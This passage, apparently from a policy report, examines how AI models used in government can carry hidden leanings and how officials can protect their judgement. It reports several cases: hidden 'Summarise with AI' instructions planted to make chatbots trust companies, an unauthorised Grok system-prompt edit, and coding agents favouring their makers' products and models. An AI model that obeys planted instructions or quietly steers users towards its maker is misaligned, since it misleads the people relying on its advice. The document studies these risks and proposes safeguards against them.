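Governments often impose consistency on purpose. The British Treasury, for example, sets a standard rate for discounting future costs and benefits, so that ministers can compare a railway with a hospital. It publishes the rate and its reasons, and economists can argue for a different one. If a model tends to merge two topics, this has an effect similar to a rule in the offices that use it, but nobody has written the rule down or given reasons for it.

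The benefit therefore depends on what the offices are for. Departments that handle similar cases should treat them alike, so a shared model can help. When a government asks several teams to assess the same proposal, it usually wants them to check each other, and sharing a model makes them worse at that.

### AI-drafted text in legislation

The claim that a British act of parliament contains AI-written text rests on unnamed officials who work on introducing AI into government. They told Dunn about it when discussing an April 2025 newspaper report that the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to write laws with AI. One said they had been tempted to reply, "We got there first." Dunn doesn't name the act or the passage, and nobody outside government can check whether the text is, for example, a definition that decides who qualifies for a benefit or a routine phrase that any drafter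 would have used.

Other countries have been more open. According to Stokel-Walker, New Zealand's legislative drafting office has tested AI for first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill. The US government plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new regulations. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments. This carries some of the same risk as Consult, because two amendments that differ only in whether a minister "may" or "must" act are almost identical as text but have very different effects.

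Laws have some protection that briefings lack, because many people read the final wording and courts can review how officials produced it. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that a US judge can strike down a rule if the agency skipped required procedures. AI can also help check laws. In Estonia, an AI tool built by a member of the public found errors in legislation that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. But none of these checks would reveal an alternative that the drafter's AI tool never suggested.

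### The April 2025 tariffs

The Trump administration's tariffs of April 2025 are the best-known case in which chatbots may have shaped a national policy. Observers worked out a formula behind the rates and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to solve trade deficits.

The administration published its own explanation. The Office of the US Trade Representative described the rates as those needed to eliminate the US trade deficit with each country, and gave a formula equivalent to:

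tariff = (imports − exports) ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε measures how strongly imports fall when their prices rise, and φ is the share of a tariff that passes into those prices. The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result and set a minimum rate of 10%. If the United States imports $100 billion of goods from a country and exports $60 billion to it, the formula gives 40% and the tariff is 20%.

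This also explains the high rates that Marsh finds nonsensical for some very poor countries. If a country sells clothes to Americans but can afford few American goods, the US trade deficit with it is large relative to its sales, whatever its trade barriers.

The official explanation covers the economics of the formula, but not who first proposed it or whether they had used a chatbot. The match with the chatbots' answers is weak evidence that they had, because officials and chatbots could have arrived at the formula separately. Dividing the deficit by imports is a fairly obvious step for anyone who wants a tariff to close a trade gap. Without records of how officials developed the formula, the question will probably remain unanswered.

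Wherever the formula came from, it shows why a second chatbot may be a poor check on the first. An official who got it from one chatbot and asked another to confirm it could well have received the same formula.

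## Who can set a model's leanings and what binds them

When many offices rely on one model, anyone who can set its leanings can influence all of their advice at once. Developers can do this through training, deployers through the system prompt, and outsiders by planting text in the documents and web pages the model reads. There are documented cases of each from 2025 or 2026, though none is known to have changed a government's policy.

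### Proven and suspected steering

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone can download. People who ran it on their own computers found that it still avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The behaviour must have come from training, because a filter on DeepSeek's website wouldn't affect those copies. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the steering was almost certainly deliberate.

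The best-known case involving a system prompt is Grok, the chatbot that xAI develops and deploys on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to direct Grok's answers on a political topic, and it then began publishing Grok's prompts. Users noticed quickly because the change was clumsy. An instruction that affected only answers about South African land reform could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

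Someone without access to a model or its prompt can still control part of what it writes by putting hidden instructions in a document it reads, as ICML's organisers proved when they used such instructions to catch reviewers. Companies have tried the same thing for profit. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarise with AI" buttons on web pages, telling the user's chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source. Although the attempts are proven, it has not been shown how often they changed the chatbots' later recommendations.

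It is also unclear how well a government can steer models by flooding the web with text. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network of sites in 33% of its tests. Researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year put the figure at 5% in their own tests. They thought the chatbots cited the network mainly where few better sources existed.

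Much of the worry inside governments is still based on suspicion. Dunn asked someone who had been closely involved in the British government's use of AI whether models could reflect the politics of the people who control them. The person took the question seriously and described a struggle between the engineers who build models, the plutocrats who own them and the politicians who want to control them. This shows that well-placed people are worried, but it is not evidence that anyone has altered a model to influence British officials.

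### Whether coding agents favour their makers' products

Commercial leanings are easier to test than political ones, because researchers can count how often a model picks its maker's product. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 13 models programming tasks in 20 scenarios, such as translating text or storing files, for which several companies sell a suitable service. Ten of the models had ties to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no ties to any company whose services were in the test, so they served as a comparison:

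bias = share of a model's choices that go to its affiliated company − share that unaffiliated models give that company

If the unaffiliated models choose Google's service 30% of the time and a Google model chooses it 49% of the time, the bias is 19 percentage points. The unaffiliated models are the baseline because any model might choose a popular service.

Six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant bias when they answered single requests. Seven of the ten also worked as agents that wrote ten linked files, and all seven then favoured their affiliated company. The three with the largest bias were:

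| Model | Affiliated company | Single requests, in points | Agent work, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 7.9 | 18.2 |

Listing the alternatives in the request didn't reliably reduce bias. In agent work, it cut Nova Pro's bias from 51.0 points to 10.6 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

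An early choice also tended to carry over into later files that had no technical need for the same supplier. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file, Google's share of the later files was 90.3%. Some of this reflects the model's general preference for Google, which it chose in the first file 75.6% of the time. That explanation works less well for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which chose Alibaba in the first file only 4.5% of the time but in those cases gave it 77.8% of the later files.

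Catal and colleagues stress that they measured what models chose, not why. A Google model may, for example, favour Google because it saw more of Google's documentation in training. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* comes closer to finding the cause of such a preference. It tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on about 3,600 decisions. Neither agent rated code higher when it was said to come from the agent's own company. But when they had to write a program that used an AI model, Claude Code chose Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time.

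The researchers then gave each agent invented performance figures showing that the rival's kit was better. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic 88% of the time. Without the Claude Code software, the same Claude model chose Anthropic only 22% of the time, and 16% when the researchers also praised the rival. In its recorded reasoning, the model in Claude Code had cited a description, supplied with the software, of when to use a guide to Anthropic's products. The description was not an instruction to prefer Anthropic, and Free Systems doesn't claim that Anthropic intended the effect.

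The agents also had to choose an AI model to act as judge in tasks such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract. Even when the prompt recommended a competitor, Claude Code appointed Claude 92% of the time. Without the surrounding software, the figure was 7%.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found a similar dependence on context. Four widely used models associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives far more than with those of competitors. The preference disappeared when the researchers queried the models through a programming interface, and when told that it was a competitor's model, a model favoured that competitor. These results suggest that deployers can create or remove some commercial leanings without retraining the model.

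AI tools don't always favour their own makers. *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) compared Claude Code with the coding agents of two Beijing companies, Moonshot and Zhipu. Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 of its answers about which company's AI model to build on. The Chinese agents never made their own makers a main recommendation when asked in English, but did in about half of their answers in Chinese. The study can't separate the effects of the models from those of the software around them, and its publisher, Amplifying, has a commercial interest in the subject because it tracks such recommendations for software vendors.

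A preference that looks self-serving can have another cause. In an earlier comparison by Amplifying, OpenAI's Codex recommended Statsig 27% of the time and Claude Code never made it the main choice. Statsig is a product-testing tool that OpenAI had bought in 2025. Ong and Vikati found that the two Chinese models recommended it almost as often as Codex did, though their developers had no reason to promote an OpenAI product.

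The effect on ordinary recommendations may also be modest. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for different uses. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than test results justified.

None of these experiments asked for advice on a policy that affects the model's maker, such as AI regulation or subsidies for data centres. They are most relevant to an official who has an agent build a prototype of a service such as a benefits calculator. A year later, the finished service could depend on one company's cloud, although nobody in the department chose that company.

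### Why a lean is hard to see

Google's translation service is a good choice, so a reviewer who examines one recommendation has nothing to object to. The bias appears only across many requests. Suppose a model has the 19-point bias in the example above, choosing Google 49% of the time when unaffiliated models choose it 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need to send about 100 requests to that model and another 100 to an unaffiliated one. Few officials will do this before asking for advice, and those who do would have to know which bias to look for.

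Users usually can't read the system prompt either, and developers may let the company that writes it keep it confidential. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), give an example in which a company building on an OpenAI model instructs it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks what the model believes, OpenAI's approved reply is an unqualified argument against affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, but says it generally gives companies wide freedom to customise its models in this way. Its usage policies do forbid some forms of deliberate deception.

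A political lean is even harder to prove, because people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. A tester can count how often an agent picks Google, but a briefing that gives more space to the costs of regulation than to its benefits might be slanted or simply reflect the evidence.

### What developers have promised

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec forbids OpenAI's models from pursuing an agenda of their own by steering users, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". By default, a model should describe the significant views on a contested issue fairly and give each attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

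OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) highlights the company's promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT, and its stated intention to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The first commitment would rule out a Grok-style instruction from OpenAI itself. But OpenAI encourages, and does not require, companies that build on its models and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the same principles. A ministry's in-house chatbot may therefore lack these protections, depending on who built it and how.

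OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests for measuring this gap, and OpenAI reports that its newer models comply better. *SpecEval* (2025) is an outside audit of 16 models, mostly against their own makers' rules. It found that GPT-4.1, now an old model, followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average and did worse on avoiding political manipulation.

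Developers also test political balance directly. In October 2025 OpenAI reported results from about 500 questions on 100 topics and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. A month later Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair presenting the same task from opposite political sides. It rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and GPT-5 in 89%. Anthropic's own model did the main grading, though the company published the method so others could repeat it.

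These tests can detect a model that writes a passionate essay for one party and a weak one for the other. They don't measure the choices that mattered in the farm trial, such as judging every programme by yield per hectare, which a model could do while treating both parties identically.

### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would instead deal with it through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who saw a shift away from treating persuasion as a core risk.

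The subject returned because of European law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four main systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet such legal requirements, therefore covers manipulation. The framework defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release handles risks such as influence operations better than testing beforehand.

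Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts, causing severe harm. If a model reaches this threshold, the company must review the case for its safety before releasing it. An update in April 2026 added lower warning levels for some types of risk.

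Anthropic considered including persuasion in its Responsible Scaling Policy but decided in the October 2024 version that the capability was too poorly understood. The policy was last updated in May 2026 and still focuses on catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's account of the policy's third version, the company handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic has signed the EU Code, so it must assess harmful manipulation regardless of what its own policy covers.

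Slanted advice to officials would probably not trigger any of these commitments. The severe harms in OpenAI's framework include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model that nudged thousands of briefings towards one kind of policy could cost a country more than that, but no single incident would account for the loss.

Companies can also rewrite voluntary frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. But GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

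### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

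The European Commission's guidelines on the ban distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Someone who persuades lawfully may appeal to reason and emotion, but is open about the system's aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people free to evaluate it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Suppose an agent argues for difference-in-differences because its training happens to favour that method. An analyst who follows the agent may well make a decision she would not otherwise have made. But the agent gave her accurate reasons she could assess, so it is hard to argue that it impaired her judgement by manipulation or deceit. It would also be hard to show significant harm from a method that a competent colleague might have chosen. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a sincere argument for a defensible option.

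A company that secretly instructed its agent to favour one side would be in a weaker legal position, because it would be hiding the system's aim. A regulator would still have to prove significant harm, which is easier if the hidden aim is to sell an unsuitable product than if it is to promote one reasonable policy over another.

The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Officials who open a chatbot already know this, so the duty does little to protect them from the model's leanings.

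### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

A government can ask for more in a contract than the law requires of everyone. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when someone asks for facts or analysis. It must also be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, and its developer may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these conditions into contracts.

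Suppliers can meet the second condition partly through disclosure, such as by providing the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results. This is the most useful part of the order for an official who wants to know whether someone has set a lean. Its main weakness is that it targets deliberate judgements, so a supplier could honestly certify that nobody had intended the agent's default choices in the farm trial.

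Critics object that the order is itself partisan, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must avoid. Its defenders can reply that a rule against hidden ideological instructions protects users of every political view. Both points have some merit. A supplier that wants to keep federal contracts has a reason to avoid whatever the current administration would call bias, and a later administration could use the same kind of rule against a different dogma.

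The deeper dispute is whether anyone can define neutrality well enough to enforce it. Suppose a minister asks for a briefing on rent control in a country where most voters favour it and most economists oppose it. A model could give each side equal space, or divide the space according to public support or the weight of expert evidence. Each rule produces a different briefing. OpenAI's rule combines acceptance with evidence but doesn't specify what to do when the two conflict.

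Refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic a form of agenda in itself, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. An agent that has to produce an estimate also has to choose a measure, such as yield per hectare or yield per dollar.

Buyers can still enforce narrower terms. A contract could require the supplier to disclose the system prompt and give notice before changing the model. It could also require the supplier to show that the model gives the same account of the evidence to ministers from different parties. An agency can check these terms without deciding which position on rent control is correct.

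### Open and publicly controlled models

Some people want governments to depend less on commercial suppliers. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, argues for "public AI", systems that public bodies or public-private consortia own or govern, with democratic oversight and records that users can check. He worries that European leaders who put policy questions to American chatbots are handing over sensitive information and influence. He also notes that OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce for $1 per agency for a year, on terms the company largely set. At that price, an agency has little immediate reason to consider alternatives, and it may find them harder to adopt once its staff and systems rely on the product.

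A government can already download an open model and run it on its own computers. It then writes the system prompt itself, and a supplier's update can't change the model's leanings overnight. Outside researchers can test the exact version that officials use. In September 2025, Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, a model whose training data and methods are also open. Researchers can search that data for the kind of political imbalance described earlier, which they can't do with most commercial models.

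A model keeps the leanings it acquired in training even when an organisation runs it on its own computers. DeepSeek's R1, an open model, avoided the subject of Tiananmen Square wherever people ran it. Developers can retrain an open model to change such behaviour, but someone has to find the problem first, and retraining can introduce new leanings.

Cost is the other main objection. Tavares cites an estimate that Europe would need to spend €500–700 billion by 2030 to have 16% of the world's AI computing capacity, matching its share of the world economy. He has a commercial interest in the argument because he runs a company that sells AI analysis to governments. A civil service needs far less capacity, and running an existing open model for a few ministries would cost a small fraction of that sum. The ministries would still need specialist staff and security. They would have more control, but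 might have to accept a weaker model and could make more mistakes as a result.

The government of the day would control the system prompt of a state-run chatbot. Officials who rely on it for impartial advice might then have as much reason to worry about their own ministers as about a foreign company. An independent body could instead run the model and publish its instructions, much as many countries protect official statistics from political influence.

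A department that keeps using a commercial model might avoid some commercial leanings by reaching the model through its own software, with instructions it has written and published. This would be cheaper than owning a model. In the Free Systems experiment, Claude's preference for Anthropic's products fell from over 80% to 22% once the researchers removed the company's software from around the model. The department would still have to test for the leanings that remain.

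## Ways of working that protect independent judgement

Even if a department can't get a model without leanings, it can change how its staff use the one they have. Each safeguard in the table targets a different route of influence. Few have been tried on professionals, and the rest are proposals or have been tested only on AI systems.

| Safeguard | Influence it targets | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
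| Recording a view before asking the AI | Persuasion and anchoring | Tests on pathology professionals, among others; influence remained |
| Having the AI argue both options | One-sided argument | Proposed, with demonstrations by designers |
| Reserving decisions for people | Choices an agent makes by default | Interviews with four experts |
| Fixing the question in advance | Choices made after seeing results | Tests on AI agents |
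| Reporting many specifications | Selective choice of method | Tests on AI agents and published papers |
| Varying prompts and models | Sycophancy and accidental leans | Tests on models |
| A second analyst without AI | Framing and shared leans | Proposed |
| Logging the AI's contributions | Influence that readers can't see | Tried on individual papers |

### Recording a view before asking the AI

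An analyst who writes down which method she would use, and why, before seeing the AI's answer can then compare the two. If she changes her mind, she and her reviewer can both see the change. Most analysts in the farm trial had no such record because the agent usually gave its answer first.

Writing a view down first is a form of "cognitive forcing", making people stop and think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the obvious one. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of it failed in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

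Professionals who commit to a view first still move a long way towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology professionals made their own estimates from tissue images and then saw an AI system's. Their final estimates gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own, whether following it made them more or less accurate. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. The experiment does not show how much making an estimate first reduced that influence.

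Other forms of cognitive forcing prompt people to question the AI's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people in Britain and the United States review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

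People prompted to look for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people asked the what-if question, but neither group differed clearly from people given no prompt. The assumptions group also had the highest raw average for accuracy, but after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no prompt (an odds ratio of 0.45). Because the assumptions prompt ranked first in one analysis and last in the other, it isn't a safe basis for office policy.

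Looking for assumptions may also help people notice judgement calls in an AI's plan, a benefit the experiment couldn't measure because it only counted planted errors. In the interviews, one participant who looked for assumptions reported noticing that the plan put one group's interests ahead of another's, though nothing in the task called for that.

Training people to recognise their own biases has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had this training made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases, and another study in which training in cognitive forcing didn't help medical students. Neither study involved AI.

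Professionals may need less forcing than these experiments imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the other studies used paid online workers who had no stake in what they judged. But participants in the farm trial mostly followed the agent even though they were doing familiar work.

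A short note takes an analyst perhaps ten minutes to write. She may also become attached to a poor first guess, so the note should include what would change her mind.

### Explanations, warnings and disclosure

An AI tool's explanation should help the user decide whether to accept its advice. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An official can quickly check a figure against a linked table, but checking whether difference-in-differences was the better method takes her about as much work as choosing the method herself.

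On questions of judgement, an AI's explanation also persuades the reader, so asking for a fuller one may increase the AI's influence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Citations reduced overreliance, as did visible inconsistencies in the incorrect explanations. A department would therefore do better to ask its AI tools for sources than for fuller explanations.

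Warnings are the easiest safeguard to add, but they often fail. The same paper describes a trial in which 400 people worked on logic questions and numerical estimates with AI advice. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on uncertain words, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

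Knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily stop it. Requarth recounts a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people playing a guessing game. Those who knew the praise had nothing to do with their performance still rated themselves higher than players who got neutral feedback. In the study of biased writing suggestions described earlier, telling people about the bias afterwards didn't undo the change in their opinions either.

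Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where participants used a biased AI system to classify tissue samples for an invented disease. Participants who were warned adopted less of the AI's bias. Warnings may have helped more here because the samples had correct classifications, so participants could look for mistakes. When both options are defensible, an analyst warned that "AI can make mistakes" has no such mistakes to look for.

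Telling people about a tool's specific values or instructions seems more promising. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on a writing assistant when they had a description of its values. In the British experiment described earlier, showing users a chatbot's hidden instructions halved its persuasive effect. But a department can disclose only the leanings it knows about, and people who rely less on a tool may also reject its good suggestions.

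### Having the AI argue both options

Having the agent argue for both options is an obvious remedy for one-sided advice. The farm trial had no group that worked this way, so the size of the benefit is unknown. However, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, lists second opinions among the measures with positive effects.

A side-by-side comparison can show that the evidence doesn't favour either option. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a tool that breaks documents into claims, evidence, assumptions and objections. In one demonstration, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The tool lists the evidence in rows, with columns for "can" and "cannot", and puts the items that best separate the two claims at the top. Much of the evidence fits both claims, so someone could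 have used it to write a one-sided summary in favour of either.

That was the designers' own example, and they didn't measure whether the tool improves decisions. Arguing both options also has limits. The model may make a better case for the option it favours, and it can't argue for a third option that nobody has mentioned. The analyst has twice as much to read, though she can limit that by requesting the two cases only for choices that could change the recommendation.

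### Reserving decisions for people

A team can list in advance the few decisions that an AI agent must bring to a person, such as the outcome measure, the comparison group and the final recommendation.

Asking users to approve every step is unreliable. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that users sometimes tune out repeated requests, which is why Claude Code has a mode that presents the whole plan for editing before work starts. But people can approve a plausible plan as carelessly as a plausible answer. A short list of decisions that the analyst must fill in herself is harder to approve without thinking.

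Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes between steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it as it works and auditing it afterwards. It describes all three as necessary but limited. Reserving decisions for people is a form of steering, so it can't catch a choice that nobody foresaw.

Vink and colleagues also asked when experts want to bring a model into their reasoning. They interviewed a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist, showing each GroundWork in a session of about an hour. No single point suited all four. The lawyer usually starts with a claim and then looks for material, whereas the analyst starts knowing very little and gradually pieces together a picture. They were happy to delegate searching, organising, summarising and building a first structure, but not professional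 judgement. The executive wanted AI to do "a lot of remembering, but not a lot of thinking".

GroundWork enforces part of that division. The model can propose a piece of evidence or an objection, but a person must accept it before it becomes part of the argument. The experts also kept the weighing of evidence for themselves. The lawyer considered which court had ruled and how recently, while the immunologist considered whether a paper had passed peer review.

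Four people recruited through the researchers' own contacts can't represent their professions, and what experts want may not protect their judgement. A first structure, for example, is risky to delegate because it determines which considerations get a heading. The data analyst gave another reason to keep some of this work, saying that he or she comes to understand the documents by organising them.

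### Fixing the question before the analysis

If an analyst settles the question and the quantity to estimate before seeing results, neither she nor her agent can adjust them to suit the answer. In the medical experiment, naming the quantity narrowed the gap between an agent's conclusions but didn't close it.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) explain in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that checking the output is not enough, because a statistics package can correctly compute a result for a sample or test the researcher never intended. Their method therefore fixes the list of claims before any tool runs. In the version for statistics, the agent also writes all the code before running any of it.

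If a claim has two readings that could give different answers, the system tests both. In a mathematical trial run, the claim was that a function's largest value is 0.37. The true maximum is about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. The system reported both results and left the choice to a person. Similarly, if a claim that one group scores higher than another doesn't specify how to test it, the statistical version runs two kinds of test.

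Eigner and colleagues haven't evaluated the statistical version, and they point out that one AI writes the code for every tool, so it could misread a claim the same way each time. Fixing the question also reduces flexibility. Data often hold surprises, and a plan that nobody may change can force a bad analysis. A better rule is to allow changes but keep the old plan and record who changed it and why. If an AI tool drafted the plan, the plan may already reflect the tool's leanings, which is a reason for the analyst to write the first version.

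### Varying specifications, prompts and models

Agents can cheaply test whether a conclusion holds under other defensible methods, as the $56 checks of management papers showed, but the results are easy to misread. If 70 of 100 specifications favour a programme, that doesn't mean it has a 70% chance of working, because many of the specifications may be near-copies of one method. Results that depend on a choice of values also need to be reported separately. Averaging results per hectare with results per dollar, for example, would hide a decision the client should make.

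An analyst can check for sycophancy and accidental bias by repeating a request with different wording or a different model. This takes minutes, and if the answer changes, she needs to look further. She learns less if the answers agree, because they may share the same bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that asking a model for several estimates instead of one doesn't remove its biases in all cases.

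### A second analyst without AI

A colleague who works from the original question without AI can catch what the other safeguards miss, such as a narrow framing or an option that every model leaves out. This safeguard also takes the most work if the colleague repeats the whole analysis.

It takes less work to ask the colleague only how he would make the main choices. Suppose there are four evenly balanced decisions, and the first analyst follows her agent 86% of the time. A colleague who chooses independently will disagree with her on two of the four, on average. If he uses an agent that leans the same way and follows it as often as she does, they will disagree on only about one (4 × 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.96). The independent colleague reveals about twice as many judgement calls.

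This works only if he really avoids AI, and more than a fifth of the peer reviewers under ICML's ban admitted using it. He also has his own leanings and may make mistakes that a tool would have caught. His choices are therefore useful for finding disagreements, but they shouldn't automatically settle them.

### Logging where the AI's choices entered

A log lets other people find an AI tool's influence on the analyst, although it doesn't prevent that influence. Analysts in the farm trial rarely mentioned the agent when they explained their decisions, so a log written from memory would miss much of its influence.

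Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, proposes a detailed method for documenting AI use in ethics research. The record has five parts:

- a short declaration of which models the author used and for what
- an index to the rest of the record
- the author's account of why the record is adequate
- logs of the work, in which each substantive revision has the old text, the new text, the model and session it came from, and the reason for the change
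- the instructions that guided the drafting, and lessons from earlier revisions

A reader should be able to tell from the record where people exercised judgement, how the work developed, and whether there is reason to think that the author understood and endorsed the result.

Loi also explains why honest people underreport AI use. Terms such as "substantial assistance" are vague, and authors compare themselves with someone who accepts everything the AI writes, so their own use seems minor. They also tend to discount early AI help if they later rewrote the text. In policy work, this would hide AI use at the stage when a chatbot is most likely to frame the question.

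The method takes a lot of work. Loi thinks it is practical only if AI tools write the record from the transcript straight after each session. He has tried it on his own papers, but nobody independent has assessed the result. He warns that AI could also fabricate a convincing log, with a plausible number of human corrections. Keeping records also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks them. Loi used the method again for *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, but the paper's account of how its ratings were collected remained wrong from January to October 2026.

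There are simpler ways to record AI use. Ntampaka et al. (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, suggest recording the tool and its version, its purpose, and which outputs the author accepted, rejected or changed. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) presents a form that takes authors through the categories of use. *LLMography* (2026) condenses the record further, with labels such as "AI-assisted, human-directed". A minister couldn't tell from such a label whether the AI chose the outcome measure.

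In their report, Eigner and colleagues list the moments when the work changed direction and say whether the person or the AI caused each one. They give no overall percentage for the AI's share because a change of concept and a thousand lines of code aren't comparable. This approach suits policy advice well, since a few choices usually matter far more than the rest.

### A two-day briefing on a job-training scheme

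In this invented example, a minister has to decide whether to extend a job-training scheme for three years, and an analyst has two days to advise. Each place costs £2,000, and the department has records of participants' earnings for the first 12 months after the course.

On the first morning, before opening any AI tool, the analyst writes half a page. She lists three options (extend, shrink or end the scheme) and notes that she leans towards extending it. She plans to compare participants with applicants who missed out because courses were full, and to count 12 months of extra earnings. She also notes that evidence that the gains fade quickly would change her mind. She saves the note with a timestamp.

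She then agrees with the minister's office that the question is whether a place raises earnings by more than it costs. She reserves four decisions for herself: the comparison group, the period, whether to allow for displacement (the possibility that participants take jobs other people would have got), and the recommendation.

She asks an AI tool for evidence only at this point, without mentioning the minister's politics or her own view. She asks for the best case for extending the scheme in one conversation and the best case for ending it in another. The tool's answers include an option missing from her note, which is to pay employers to hire jobseekers. She opens the original source for every claim she plans to use.

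That afternoon, a colleague spends 45 minutes choosing a comparison group, a period and a way to treat displacement, without using AI or seeing her note. He prefers to compare participants with similar jobseekers who never applied. Each of the three decisions now has two defensible answers, which makes eight specifications. The agent writes the code for all eight, and the analyst approves it before the agent opens the earnings data.

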